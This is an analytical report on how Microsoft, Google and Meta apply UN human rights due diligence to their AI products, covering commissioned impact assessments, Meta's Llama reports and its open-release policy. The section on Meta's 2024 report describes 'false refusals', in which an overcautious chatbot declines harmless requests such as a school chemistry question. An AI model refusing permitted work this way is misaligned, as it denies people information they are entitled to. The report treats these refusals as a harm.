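# How Microsoft, Google and Meta have applied human rights due diligence to AI products

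## What do the UN Guiding Principles ask of an AI company, and what have these three promised?

Human rights due diligence is the continuing process by which a company looks for harm that its business does to people's rights, acts on what it finds, checks the results and reports them. The standard account is in the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (UNGPs), a set of 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Microsoft, Google and Meta have each publicly committed to the UNGPs. Their commitments extend to how their AI products affect people, whether those products are cloud services, chatbots or Meta's Llama models, which outsiders can download and run themselves.

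John Ruggie, then the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights, led the drafting of the Guiding Principles. Principles 1 to 10 set out the duty of states to protect people from abuse by businesses, Principles 11 to 24 the responsibility of companies to respect rights, and Principles 25 to 31 the means of remedy. The principles are not legally binding, and their opening text expressly disclaims any new obligation in international law. Under Principle 11, a company should avoid infringing people's rights and should address any harm it is involved in, wherever it operates and whatever local law permits. It cannot offset a harm in one place by doing good in another.

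### Four steps, then remedy

Under Principle 15 a company needs a policy commitment, a due diligence process and a way to remedy harm. The most senior level of the company should approve the policy (Principle 16), and the commentary extends it to things a human rights team rarely controls, such as staff incentives and lobbying. Principle 17 then divides due diligence into four steps, each with a principle of its own:

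1. Identify (Principle 18). The company works out whom its activities could hurt and how, checking against all internationally recognised rights. It consults the people affected or, where it can't, credible substitutes such as human rights defenders. It does this before a launch or a new business relationship, and again at intervals.
2. Act (Principle 19). It gives the problem to someone with the authority and budget to deal with it.
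3. Track (Principle 20). It checks whether the response worked, using indicators and feedback from outside as well as inside.
4. Communicate (Principle 21). It gives outsiders enough information to judge whether the response was adequate. Companies with severe risks should report formally. There is an exception for "legitimate requirements of commercial confidentiality", which turns out to matter a good deal.

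Under Principle 22, a company that finds it has caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in providing one. The remedy could be an apology, compensation or a guarantee that the harm will not recur.

Unlike ordinary corporate risk management, human rights due diligence is concerned with risks to people. Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. Specialists call the most severe risks salient. Due diligence should also start early, because how the parties structure a contract can raise or lower a risk.

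### Cause, contribute, directly linked

Under Principles 13, 19 and 22, a company's responsibilities depend on whether it causes a harm, contributes to it or is directly linked to it. A company causes a harm when its own activities bring it about, and contributes when its activities help someone else do so. It is directly linked when it did neither, but its products, services or operations are connected to the harm through a business relationship.

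A hypothetical cloud firm sells a speech-recognition service to a police force, which uses it to transcribe intercepted phone calls. If the firm secretly keeps the recordings and trains its next model on them, the firm itself has caused the invasion of privacy. It should stop, and it owes the callers a remedy.

Suppose instead that the police want to identify speakers of a minority language. The firm's engineers tune the service for that language, knowing that officers will detain people based on transcripts nobody checks. The firm has contributed to the arrests, even though the police make them. It should stop contributing by withdrawing the tuned version, use its leverage over the police to reduce any remaining harm, and cooperate in a remedy for the people wrongly held.

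Now suppose the firm sold its ordinary service, vetted the customer and prohibited this use in the contract, but the police went ahead anyway. The detentions are directly linked to the firm's service. The firm need not provide the remedy itself, though it may choose to help, but it must use its leverage, for instance by threatening to suspend the account. If it has no leverage, it should try to gain some, perhaps by acting with other suppliers. If that fails, it should consider ending the contract, after weighing the harm that leaving might do. While it stays, it should be able to show what it is doing about the abuse.

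Most disputes are about whether a company contributed to a harm or was only directly linked to it, because the answer decides whether the company owes the victims anything. The classification can also change. The commentary to Principle 13 counts omissions as activities, so if the firm learns of the detentions and renews the contract anyway, "directly linked" becomes hard to defend. Principle 22 applies where companies "identify" that they have caused or contributed to harm, so the company that might have to pay is the first to classify its own role.

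The UN Human Rights Office runs the B-Tech Project to interpret the UNGPs for technology companies. OHCHR B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) addresses this border for end use, meaning what customers and users do with a product once they have it. According to B-Tech, a company can contribute to a harm even when a third party inflicts it with the company's product, depending on how the company designs, promotes, deploys, sells and licenses that product. For the invented firm, the relevant questions are who built the minority-language feature, whether sales staff pitched it as a way of finding suspects, and what the licence allowed. The firm could have contributed to the harm through its sales pitch even if the algorithm was not at fault.

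Criminal law has a separate threshold. According to the commentary to Principle 17, the weight of international case law treats aiding and abetting as knowingly giving practical help that has a substantial effect on a crime. A company can have responsibilities under the UNGPs even when its conduct is well below that threshold.

### Why AI strains the scheme

In a 2022 report to the Human Rights Council, the United Nations Human Rights Office observed that the harms of digital technology appear mostly in how it is used, and gave the example of a state using a product for extrajudicial surveillance. A company that sells one machine to one buyer can at least ask what the machine is for, but AI companies often can't, for three reasons.

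Microsoft, Google and Meta make general-purpose AI products. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) covers the businesses that supply data, train large "foundation" models, build products on them and offer those products to users. BSR is a nonprofit consultancy and membership network, and all three companies are members. BSR notes that a foundation model's uses are probably still undetermined when a developer trains it, which makes targeted safeguards hard to design. The businesses closest to a particular use can see its risks better, but many are small and lack the skills or money to act. BSR recommends that businesses along the chain cooperate and provide a single point of contact for remedy, so that they cannot send a complainant from one company to the next.

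Technology vendors also often lack a full view of who buys their products and what happens next, because they sell through resellers, according to CSR.dk's *Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels*, which introduces a brief by the consultancy BSR that Hewlett Packard Enterprise funded. BSR's *Human Rights Due Diligence of Products and Services* acknowledges that the number of products and users makes traditional due diligence unfeasible in some cases, and proposes shared standards and sector-wide assessments. This argument is fair for a million small accounts but much weaker for a defence ministry with a negotiated contract. The commentary to Principle 17 already allows for value chains too long for a company to examine everyone. The company should start where the risk is greatest, and may choose on grounds that include a client's operating context.

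Downloadable models are the hardest case. Ranking Digital Rights, a group that grades technology companies on human rights, points out in its *Preliminary Standards for Generative AI* (2023) that others can adapt a foundation model without the provider's involvement, and sometimes without the provider being able to monitor them. A cloud company can close a customer's account, but a company that has released a model's files cannot shut down copies running on other people's machines. Nearly all its leverage comes before release, in the testing, the licence terms and the decision whether to release at all, so due diligence that starts afterwards can change little.

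### What the three companies have promised

Of the three commitments, only Meta's has a clear starting date. The company adopted its policy in March 2021, when it was still called Facebook. In its *Corporate Human Rights Policy*, Meta states that it is "committed to respecting human rights as set out in" the UNGPs. It also states that human rights guide its work "when building, testing and deploying" products that use AI. Facebook's earlier version of the policy already had nearly the same sentence about AI. Meta also recognises the importance of the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

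Meta's human rights policy recognises the OECD principles, one of which calls for enough disclosure that people can understand and challenge what an AI system decides about them. *Facebook's Inch Deep, Mile-Wide Human Rights Policy*, from the free-expression group PEN America, welcomed the reference but found nothing in the policy on algorithmic transparency, and complained of a gap between recognising a principle and acting on it. The complaint is a good one, because Meta's AI clause describes what guides its work but sets no test that a product could fail.

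Microsoft "commits to respecting" the UNGPs in its Global Human Rights Statement and undertakes to look for harms that it may cause, contribute to or be directly linked with. The commitment is undated, although the company's human rights centre dates from 2013. Microsoft promises a responsible approach to AI through its own AI principles, so the link between that promise and the UNGPs is indirect. It also argues at some length that it can do more for rights by operating in difficult countries than by staying out. This argument is compatible with Principle 19, under which a company should weigh the consequences of leaving, but it also gives Microsoft a standing reason to stay.

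Google commits on its *Human Rights* page to "upholding the standards established in" the UNGPs, again without a date. The page does not mention AI, but it refers to "responsible decision-making around emerging technologies" and applies the commitment to all Google products, with Cloud among the examples. Google set out its AI commitments separately, in its AI Principles.

The companies divide the work as follows.

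| Company | Who runs the work | Executive oversight | Board oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Technology and Human Rights Center | Vice Chair and President | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee |
| Google | Human Rights Program | Senior management, with a Human Rights Executive Council | Audit and Compliance Committee of Alphabet, Google's parent |
| Meta | Human Rights Director and team, in the global policy division | Chief Global Affairs Officer and Chief Legal Officer | The board "or a committee thereof"; no committee named |

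The executive titles for Meta come from its *Human rights report* (2026), which covers 2025. Microsoft's board committee is responsible for both AI and human rights, and Alphabet's board added civil and human rights to its committee's charter in 2020. Below board level, the roles are similar. Google's program and Meta's director advise product teams and conduct due diligence, while Microsoft's center "prioritizes and coordinates" it. None of the three companies says these staff can stop a launch or refuse a sale, though they may have more influence in practice than the public commitments show.

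### What GNI membership adds

All three companies belong to the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a group of companies, campaigners, academics and investors. Members accept its principles on freedom of expression and privacy, and an independent assessor periodically reviews how they apply them, especially when a government demands user data or the removal of content. This is the only part of the three companies' commitments that outsiders check on a regular schedule. Meta's fourth assessment covered April 2022 to December 2024. Meta reports that GNI's board unanimously found it had made "good faith efforts to implement the GNI Principles, with improvement over time".

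However, GNI's principles address by name only two of the eight salient risks on Meta's own list. The risks outside their scope include discrimination, life and liberty, children's interests and health. GNI's principles would bear on the invented police force's demand for a user's recordings. But when the same force buys a transcription service, it is a customer, and the wrongful arrests that follow are mainly a matter of liberty and fair trial. A good GNI result is therefore evidence about how a company handles government demands, but weak evidence about the AI it sells to governments.

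### How a commissioned assessment works

To examine a single product more closely, a company can pay an outside firm, commonly BSR, the consultancy Article One or the law firm Foley Hoag, to carry out a human rights impact assessment (HRIA). BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025) describes the usual process in seven steps: define the scope, secure internal support, gather evidence, interview people inside and outside the company, list the possible harms, rank them by severity and likelihood, and recommend action.

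The client can influence the assessment at several of these points. The scope decides whether the assessors examine a model, a feature or a particular sale, and a narrow scope can leave out the customer who matters most. The staff who will use the findings may comment on drafts. Outside interviews take place "if feasible and appropriate", and BSR acknowledges that reaching affected users directly is difficult. The process is therefore less independent than an audit. The findings can still be useful, since assessors need inside access to learn how a product works and a report that no product team accepts will change nothing. BSR also says the method is largely qualitative and does not replace technical testing.

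The client then decides whether to publish. Meta reserves the right to "occasionally choose to publish" an individual piece of due diligence if it thinks that would advance the field. BSR wrote in its assessment guide that companies had commissioned many standalone assessments of AI but had fully published none. In its value-chain report of the same month, BSR wrote that "few" had been fully published and cited Microsoft's assessment of its enterprise cloud and AI business. BSR assessed Google's celebrity-recognition tool in 2019, but only an executive summary was made public.

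Companies can defend this by citing the confidentiality exception to Principle 21, since an assessment may describe unreleased products or named customers. They presumably also see that a frank finding that they contributed to harm would help a claimant's lawyer. Yet under the same principle, companies should give outsiders enough information to evaluate their response, and a summary that omits the recommendations a company rejected does not do so. The UN Human Rights Office has since moved towards disclosure. Its 2026 report on AI recommends publishing impact assessments, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*.

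## What did the commissioned assessments examine, and what changed?

Google hired BSR to assess one narrow product before its release, and BSR worked with the team building it. Microsoft hired Foley Hoag to assess its established business with American police and immigration agencies, but Foley Hoag did not review the contracts.

### Google's celebrity recognition tool

Google planned to sell media companies a tool that would identify celebrities in individual scenes or even frames of their footage by matching faces against a database of licensed images. It hired the consultancy BSR while engineers were still developing the tool. For its *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), BSR worked with the product team and the staff who apply Google's AI Principles. Google paid for the work, and BSR kept editorial control.

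BSR argued that celebrities attract harassment and hate speech on a much larger scale than most private people, and that labelled images could help someone make fake or inciting material about them. There is also no agreed definition of a celebrity, so children could end up in the database. BSR considered the risk lower for mainstream films than for news, user-generated video or closed-circuit television.

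BSR's main recommendations, and Google's published responses, were as follows.

| BSR's recommendation | What Google said it intended to do |
|---|---|
| Define "celebrity" narrowly, to cover people who actively sought a public role | Include only people whose main profession involves voluntarily being the subject of media attention |
| Offer an opt-out | Let celebrities ask Google to remove them from its database |
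| Vet customers | Sell only to entertainment, media and sports companies that declare a permitted use |
| Limit the content by contract | Allow only professionally filmed material that the customer owns or has consent to use |
| Discuss real uses with customers regularly, and train them | No response given |

The first four are concrete restrictions that Google accepted at the design stage, when a product is still easy to change. But they are statements of intent and do not show how Google enforced them. The opt-out is also weaker than the informed consent that BSR started from, because people have to discover that they are in the database before they can ask to be removed.

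The published summary does not say whether Google agreed to hold regular conversations with customers, and this is its most important omission. BSR proposed these conversations because Google had limited insight into how customers used the tool, which made the contract terms hard to enforce. If a broadcaster ran security-camera footage through it, for example, Google might never find out.

BSR warned that celebrity recognition products may identify some groups, such as people of certain races, more accurately than others. But it did not review data on the tool's performance, which went through a separate process, so the summary does not show whether Google's product had this fault.

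Some of the risks were beyond Google's control. BSR expected that once governments learned broadcasters could find a named person in their archives, they would make more demands to blur or remove footage of politically active celebrities, or to hand over data on where those celebrities had been. If Google turned a customer away, a competitor without similar controls might sell to that customer instead. BSR therefore recommended common industry standards and asked media companies to do their own due diligence and set up complaint procedures.

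### Microsoft's sales to US police and immigration agencies

Microsoft commissioned its best-known assessment under pressure from shareholders. In June 2021 the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, filed a resolution asking for an independent study of the company's government business. Open MIC, a nonprofit that works with investors on technology companies, helped develop the resolution. It cited contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the New York police and the Department of Defense, according to Open MIC's *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector*. Microsoft agreed to the study that October, and the shareholders withdrew the resolution. Open MIC's *Facing Investor Pressure, Microsoft Agrees to Publish Independent Human Rights Impact Assessment* announced that the study would cover law enforcement, immigration enforcement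 "and other government contracts" and was due in 2022.

*A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (Smith, Hart and colleagues, 2023), published in June 2023, covered police and immigration agencies but left out the military. Microsoft's executives had argued that including it would make the study too broad. Many of the roughly twenty civil society representatives who discussed this with the assessors were disappointed, because the resolution had expressly asked for military contracts to be covered.

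The assessors, from Foley Hoag, did not review individual contracts with civilian agencies either, because they said the contracts were confidential and too numerous. The workload concern is understandable, but the assessment therefore left out some of the best evidence on whether Microsoft had contributed to any harm.

The assessors drew on policies, internal documents, public sources and interviews with more than fifty people. The interviewees included eleven senior Microsoft executives and representatives of 35 outside organisations, such as racial justice and immigrant rights groups. Three former officials gave the government's perspective. The assessors describe no interviews with people the police had stopped or detained.

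Smith and colleagues identified three kinds of harm that Microsoft's products might be connected to: discriminatory surveillance, invasion of privacy, and discriminatory arrest and imprisonment. They wrote that police "likely have already" abused these technologies. They then considered Microsoft's responsibility separately for each way it supplied the technologies. Azure, in the table below, is Microsoft's cloud platform.

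| What Microsoft supplied | Example | Microsoft's involvement in any harm | What the assessors advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| General cloud and AI services | Azure services licensed to ICE | "At most" directly linked | Reduce the harm anyway, as best practice |
| A marketplace for other companies' apps | IDentify, a tool for identifying suspects | No formal classification | Reduce the harm anyway |
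| Systems that Microsoft helped to design | New York's Domain Awareness System | Directly linked, though contribution was "a close one" | Reduce the harm, and consider helping with remedy |

Microsoft argued that its Azure services were "inert" platforms, comparable to the materials a city buys to build a bridge, and the assessors largely accepted the comparison. They saw good arguments on both sides of whether Microsoft was even directly linked to abuses by a police force that built its own software on Azure. The customer designs and runs the application, which weighs against a link, but the services are exceptionally powerful and public agencies lack the resources to develop anything as sophisticated themselves. The assessors left the question open and advised Microsoft to act as if it had a duty to reduce the harm.

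The Domain Awareness System was a harder case for Microsoft. Microsoft and the New York City Police Department developed it together in 2012, originally for counterterrorism. It combines live camera feeds, licence-plate reader data, emergency calls, arrest records and gunshot alerts. Microsoft described the system as "tailor made" for its users, and the police were to receive 30 percent of the revenue from sales to other customers. Nearly all the racial justice and civil liberties groups the assessors interviewed had serious concerns about Microsoft's role.

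To decide between contribution and direct linkage, the assessors used two examples from UN guidance. A company that builds and maintains a detention camp where guards mistreat inmates may contribute to the abuse. A bank may be only directly linked to harm if it lends to a business that then evicts communities in breach of agreed standards. The assessors thought a police system intended for public safety was closer to the bank example. If they had found contribution, Microsoft would have owed a remedy to people the system had harmed. They suggested that Microsoft consider supporting remedies voluntarily.

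### Did the assessors use the wrong test?

Open MIC objected that the assessors had ignored the B-Tech Project's guidance on end use, although it was published well before the study began. This is correct, as the assessment cites none of the B-Tech papers. Open MIC argued that applying the guidance properly might have led to a finding of contribution, and so to a duty to help with remedy.

The omission made less difference than Open MIC implied. The assessors relied on factors that Ruggie, the Guiding Principles' chief drafter, set out in 2017. He asked how far a business had enabled, encouraged or motivated a harm, whether it could or should have known about the harm, and how good its efforts to reduce it were. B-Tech's factors are nearly the same: whether the company facilitated the harm, gave users an incentive to cause it, or failed to act on a risk it knew or should have known about.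 The assessors also did not deny that a technology company can contribute to harm through end use. Their "at most" applied to customers who license Azure with no further help from Microsoft.

The weakness is that they did not work through all of Ruggie's factors for New York. They said that Microsoft had not encouraged or motivated abuse, which is surely right, but they left out the other factors. Their finding of direct linkage assumed that the system could enable abuse, and elsewhere they wrote that Microsoft knew that policing abuses were systematic and severe. Both points favour a finding of contribution instead.

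There is still a reasonable case for the assessors' conclusion. If enabling a harm were enough to count as contributing to it, almost every supplier to a police force would be a contributor. Microsoft had also taken some precautions, such as barring US police from its Azure facial recognition service. The NYPD's policy for the Domain Awareness System prohibits racial profiling and states that the system does not use facial recognition. But the assessment does not describe the safeguards Microsoft itself built into this system or demanded from the NYPD, so its "directly linked" judgment is defensible but not well supported.

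Open MIC's complaint about the building-materials comparison is stronger. A steel supplier loses control of the steel on delivery, whereas a cloud company continues to run the service and can suspend it. Azure's terms allow Microsoft to suspend service if a customer breaks the ban on police facial recognition. People consulted for an earlier assessment of Microsoft's AI, in 2018, also named a continuing relationship with the customer as a source of leverage, along with customisation and the difficulty of replacing the product. These points matter for other companies too, since Foley Hoag recommended its study to the whole industry as a "valuable blueprint" in Mondaq's *Foley Hoag Conducts Independent Human Rights Impact Assessment Commissioned By Microsoft*.

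### What Microsoft did with the 23 recommendations

The study found that Microsoft's teams did not usually follow a formal procedure for identifying human rights risks. They relied on lawyers and policy staff to notice problems and pass them upwards, and one executive described the company as having a history of being "as skinny as it can be". The assessors also found no contract clause that made use of a product conditional specifically on respect for human rights.

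Smith and colleagues made 23 recommendations, most of them only that Microsoft "consider" a step. They proposed that Microsoft refer to its human rights statement in government contracts, offer human rights training to agencies, and open a channel for civil society groups to report harm. They also suggested a database of the due diligence on high-risk products and the effects of those products. The second-to-last recommendation was a further assessment of Microsoft's military business, which would have filled the largest gap in the study.

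Open MIC supported the recommendations and asked Microsoft to publish a timetable. Two years later, *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, a 2025 shareholder briefing, found no public confirmation that the military assessment had taken place. By then Microsoft faced allegations about the Israeli defence ministry's use of its technology. The briefing is less fair when it groups the 2023 study with reviews that found "no evidence" of harm. The assessors made the much narrower finding that there was no evidence Microsoft had caused harm.

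Some later changes resemble the recommendations. The assessors had proposed adding human rights prompts to the form employees use to report concerns. Microsoft announced in its *Human Rights Transparency Report 2025* (2025) that it had expanded the ways employees can report concerns about how customers use its technology, and that it was improving its review of contracts before signing. But Microsoft presented these changes as part of its response to the Israeli case, so the assessment may have contributed little to them.

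Microsoft's enterprise contracts now also include a code of conduct for its AI services. The code requires human oversight and prohibits uses that harm people. This partly addresses the criticism of the contracts, although a customer can also do harm with ordinary cloud storage.

In July 2026, a shareholder proposal again raised Microsoft's dealings with ICE, one of the customers the assessors had studied. The proposal, from IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice centre, cited reports that Microsoft's cloud was helping ICE carry out an immigration crackdown, and noted that employees had filed internal ethics reports. Microsoft replied that it did "not believe" ICE was using the cloud for mass surveillance. A record of how high-risk agencies use its products, of the kind the assessors had recommended, would have better equipped the company to give a fuller answer.

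### Microsoft's assessments of AI as a whole

The evidence of change is strongest for the 2018 assessment. Microsoft calls it "foundational" to the responsible AI programme that the company started in 2019, when it also set up its Office of Responsible AI and introduced its internal AI standard. The timing is consistent with that account, but Microsoft already had AI principles by 2018 and does not link any specific rule to a specific finding.

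In 2024 Microsoft commissioned a second assessment, on how it develops and deploys generative AI. Only the executive summary is public. In its annual report, Microsoft does not name the assessor or list the recommendations. It says that this study and a parallel one of the whole business "confirmed" that its policies address its most salient risks, and that they helped it see where to strengthen governance, training and outside engagement. That description is too general to show whether Microsoft changed any product.

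The parallel study of the whole business, also by an outside expert, did revise Microsoft's list of priorities. In fiscal year 2021 the company had five: responsible sourcing, accessibility, digital safety, data protection, and free expression together with privacy. The new list merges digital safety with privacy and adds responsible AI and labour rights. Foley Hoag had said in 2023 that the priorities would need to account for racial discrimination by high-risk government agencies. The new list has no heading for discrimination or government customers, though both could come under responsible AI.

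BSR's February 2025 assessment of generative AI covered the whole value chain rather than one company. *Human Rights Across the Generative AI Value Chain* (Hoh, Nigam and colleagues, 2025) includes the assessment and eight guides for the staff who run companies' AI programmes, on topics such as stakeholder engagement, disclosure and remedy. Such work can give companies a common method, but it cannot show what Microsoft, Google or Meta did about a particular risk.

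### How internal reviews differ

Companies also review AI products internally, and these reviews can cover far more products than outside consultants could. Under Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, a product team fills in an impact assessment at the design stage. The team must identify who will use the system's outputs, who will be subject to the resulting decisions, and which groups might receive worse service. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary disclosure that the OECD publishes, adds that teams should consider "unsupported" uses, meaning foreseeable uses that they did not design or evaluate the system for.

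Such a review measures a product mainly against the company's own rules. Microsoft's six AI principles include fairness, privacy and transparency, while Foley Hoag worked from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and so had to consider arbitrary detention and the right to asylum. The reviewers are company employees, although the Standard recommends that they talk to people from marginalised groups. At Google, the two kinds of review overlapped in the celebrity project, where the AI Principles staff worked directly with BSR. BSR has since published advice on building human rights methods into companies' other AI impact assessments, which would reduce the need to commission a consultant each time.

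An internal process can also keep up with the technology more easily than a commissioned study that takes a year. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) already lists the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, among the trends the company is adapting to.

Microsoft's strictest internal check is its Sensitive Uses review. The Office of Responsible AI examines systems whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury, or restrict human rights. Human rights specialists may join when a system needs extra safeguards. However, Microsoft says the review begins when its own employees help develop or deploy the system. A police force that builds its own surveillance tool on Azure may therefore never trigger the review, although separate access rules cover a few services, such as facial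 recognition, regardless of who builds the application.

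## What do Meta's annual reports say about Llama and generative AI?

Meta publicly describes its human rights due diligence on generative AI mainly in its annual human rights reports. Its lists of published human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) include none for a Llama model or for Meta AI, its chatbot. The annual reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025 discuss both products, but all three rely on a 2022 ranking of risks, made before Meta had released any Llama model.

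### The 2022 ranking of risks

The consultancy BSR produced this ranking, the Comprehensive Human Rights Salient Risk Assessment, in partnership with Meta. BSR did desk research, drew on Meta's earlier due diligence, and held more than a dozen meetings with civil society groups, UN representatives and investors. It ranked possible harms by severity and likelihood. Meta explained in its 2022 report that the ranking covered "inherent" risks, meaning risks before a company adds safeguards.

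The eight highest-ranked rights were free expression, privacy, equality, life and liberty, the best interests of the child, political participation, freedom of association, and health. These are broad enough to cover most of the harms a chatbot could cause, so the list is still reasonably relevant.

Meta based its 2025 report on its 2022 assessment, although under the Guiding Principles companies should reassess at intervals. The 2022 ranking of risks may be out of date. In 2022 Meta mostly hosted what other people wrote, but a chatbot produces the words itself, so when it demeans someone, Meta may have caused the harm rather than merely being linked to it. That could change how likely a harm is and what Meta owes the person harmed.

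Outsiders also can't tell how much attention BSR gave to generative AI, because Meta published only a summary. The 2022 report's examples of privacy risks were government demands for data, the exposure or scraping of personal information, and targeted advertising. Two years later, Meta said the same assessment had also identified the risk that generative AI models might process personal data in ways people do not expect. The 2025 report no longer included that example.

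### How the three reports compare

The table sets out the risks from generative AI that Meta named each year, what it did about them, and any result it measured.

| Year covered | Published | Pages | Main AI risks named | Main actions | Results measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | September 2024 | 56 | Hateful, biased or false output; loss of privacy; developers ignoring instructions | Safety testing, licence terms, safety tools, fixes to faulty products | Translation fault fixed within 90 minutes |
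| 2024 | December 2025 | 65 | Unexpected use of personal data; needless refusals; election deepfakes; government demands | Reviews before launch, optional filters, labels on AI content | AI content was under 1% of fact-checked misinformation in a group of major elections; over 5.7 million posts and other items carried AI labels around the European Parliament elections |
| 2025 | August 2026 | 34 | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse; harm to teenagers; loss of privacy | Frontier AI Framework, parental controls, private processing of messages | None for Llama or Meta AI |

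Meta published its 2024 report almost a year after the period it covered. SMEX, a digital rights group that works in West Asia and North Africa, called it "long-overdue" and suspected that Meta had chosen a date just before the holidays to avoid scrutiny. There is no proof of that motive, but the delay made the report less useful, because Meta had already partly dismantled the election safeguards it described. In January 2025 Meta had loosened its rules on hateful conduct and announced the end of its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. Meta explained in a footnote that it left these changes out because they fell outside the reporting year.

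That report's figure for AI misinformation in elections, under 1%, counts only what fact-checkers rated, so it was always a partial measure. Without fact-checkers in the United States, Meta can't repeat the measurement there.

SMEX also complained that the AI section read like an advertisement, with "limited and generic mention of the safeguards". This is partly fair, since the section opens with a list of new products and soon cites 650 million Llama downloads and nearly 600 million monthly users of Meta AI. But it has the fullest discussion in the three reports of how safety measures can restrict people's rights.

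Meta says it "shortened and simplified" the 2025 report, which is about half as long. A year earlier, Meta had listed its published HRIAs and disclosed that its human rights director had briefed the board's Audit and Risk Oversight Committee. The 2025 report omits the list and doesn't mention a board briefing.

### The failures of October 2023

In the days after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, outsiders alerted Meta to faults in its AI tools. Its machine translation had added the word "terrorist" to some users' Instagram profiles, and its image generator had made stickers that depicted Palestinians as violent.

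Meta issued an emergency fix for the translations within 90 minutes of learning about the fault. It corrected the stickers by adding known surnames to the model and training its image models further to avoid harmful associations with conflicts. Meta attributed the faults to its training data and to "hallucinations", the term for fabricated model output.

This is the most complete account of an AI harm in any of the three reports, since Meta described the fault, the probable cause and the repair. Meta did not say how many profiles were affected, whether it had contacted their owners, or why its own testing had missed the problem. Both tools were Meta's own, so under the Guiding Principles it probably caused the harm and owed the people affected a remedy. The repair protected other users but did not help people who had already been described as terrorists in their profiles.

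### The argument over open release

Meta could fix the translations and stickers because it ran the software. It doesn't have that control over copies of Llama that developers have downloaded, but it argues that releasing the model openly is good for human rights overall.

In its 2023 report, Meta argued that openness lets people affected by a biased model find the bias themselves, lowers the cost of innovation, and lets communities adapt models to their own languages. The next year it added that governments find it harder to censor a model that people can run offline. It cited a chatbot that gives healthcare providers accurate information on vaccines and a project that used Korean data to improve AI safeguards. The language argument is persuasive, because a large company has little commercial reason to serve small groups of speakers. But a few good projects are weak evidence about the overall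 effect of models downloaded 650 million times.

The censorship argument also has a drawback that Meta did not discuss. If a government cannot force a change to a downloaded model, Meta cannot make one either. A developer whose copy of Llama linked Palestinians with violence would have to notice the fault and correct it without Meta's help.

Meta acknowledged part of this problem in 2023, writing that developers "may ignore" its instructions and deploy models in unsafe ways. In response, it tested models before release, included an Acceptable Use Policy in the licence, published a guide to responsible use, and offered free tools such as Llama Guard, which developers can use to block harmful requests and answers.

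The AI chapter of the 2024 report does not repeat that admission. With the release of Llama 3 in April 2024, Meta began leaving more of the protection to developers, emphasising safeguards that they add around the model. It made protections against some offensive but lawful speech optional, but kept basic protections against child exploitation material in the model itself.

Meta reasoned that different audiences need different limits. That is sensible, since a novelist's writing assistant should not have the same filters as a homework helper. But this approach relies on the judgment of developers who, by Meta's own account, might ignore its advice. The AI passages of the three reports contain no example of Meta enforcing its use policy against a developer.

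### Refusals, new countries and government demands

Meta has more control over its own chatbot, and the 2024 report gives more detail on how the company used that control. One concern was "false refusals", in which an overcautious safeguard makes a model decline a harmless request, such as discussing a classic novel that contains a slur or answering a school chemistry question. Meta treated these refusals as a harm to free expression and access to information.

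This is a good use of human rights analysis, because companies can easily overlook the harm that refusing can do. But Meta reported only "substantial progress", without a figure, and gave no figure for the opposite error, when a model answers a request it should have refused. Readers would need both error rates to know whether a model refuses less often because it has become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones or because its developer has relaxed the rules.

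In 2024 Meta also launched its chatbot in more than 40 additional countries. Meta says that before each launch it evaluated the human rights risks and had testers try to provoke harmful answers suited to the local context. This is the sort of early, country-by-country review that the Guiding Principles call for. However, the report does not identify any risks that these reviews found, or any launch that Meta delayed or changed because of them.

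Some of the new countries have weak legal protection for speech, so Meta used its GNI commitments to develop an approach for handling government demands to restrict what the chatbot says. The report does not describe this approach or give the number of demands.

GNI's latest finding of "good faith efforts" supports Meta's claim that it handles government demands responsibly, but Meta does not say whether the assessors examined any demands that concerned AI. GNI's board used the same words about Meta in 2022, and Meta explained then that GNI applies this standard to every member company.

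### The assessment Meta has not published

A published HRIA could have shown what the reviews before launch found. Meta says it carries out HRIAs particularly to prepare for new products and features, and its usual example is end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. BSR assessed Meta's plan to extend encryption across its messaging apps and made 45 recommendations. Meta published the full results and its response to the recommendations in 2022, and later issued updates on its progress.

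Outsiders could read about the risks of default encryption well over a year before Meta began turning it on for personal chats on Messenger in December 2023. Llama and Meta AI arguably deserved the same treatment, given how many people use them. Meta may well have done comparable work internally, and its 2023 report lists generative AI among the products on which its human rights experts advised, but it has not published any such work.

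Amnesty International, in *The Human Rights Report makes no mention of the root cause* (2022), called it "unacceptable" that Meta had published only a summary of its assessment of India. Meta has not listed even a summary for generative AI.

### What the 2025 framework covers

In 2025 Meta released Llama 4 and published a Frontier AI Framework for its most advanced models. Under the framework, staff identify catastrophic outcomes to prevent and work out how different attackers might use a model to cause them. They then test the model, add safeguards, assess the remaining risk and decide whether to release it.

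The framework is the only process in the three reports that Meta describes as ending in a decision on release, which is the right time to assess a downloadable model. But it covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so a model that discriminated against an ethnic group or gave dangerous advice to a child could pass all its tests. Meta describes other safeguards for Llama 4, such as filtering the training data, but does not link them to a similar decision. It also does not report how Llama 4 performed against the framework's thresholds.

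Meta was more specific about privacy. It developed Private Processing so that people could use Meta AI on WhatsApp, for instance to summarise their messages, without Meta or WhatsApp being able to read those messages. The system handles each request in a sealed part of a cloud server and does not store the messages afterwards. Meta published a technical paper on the design, which outside experts can examine. The system currently covers only some optional WhatsApp features.

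### The chatbot rules for children

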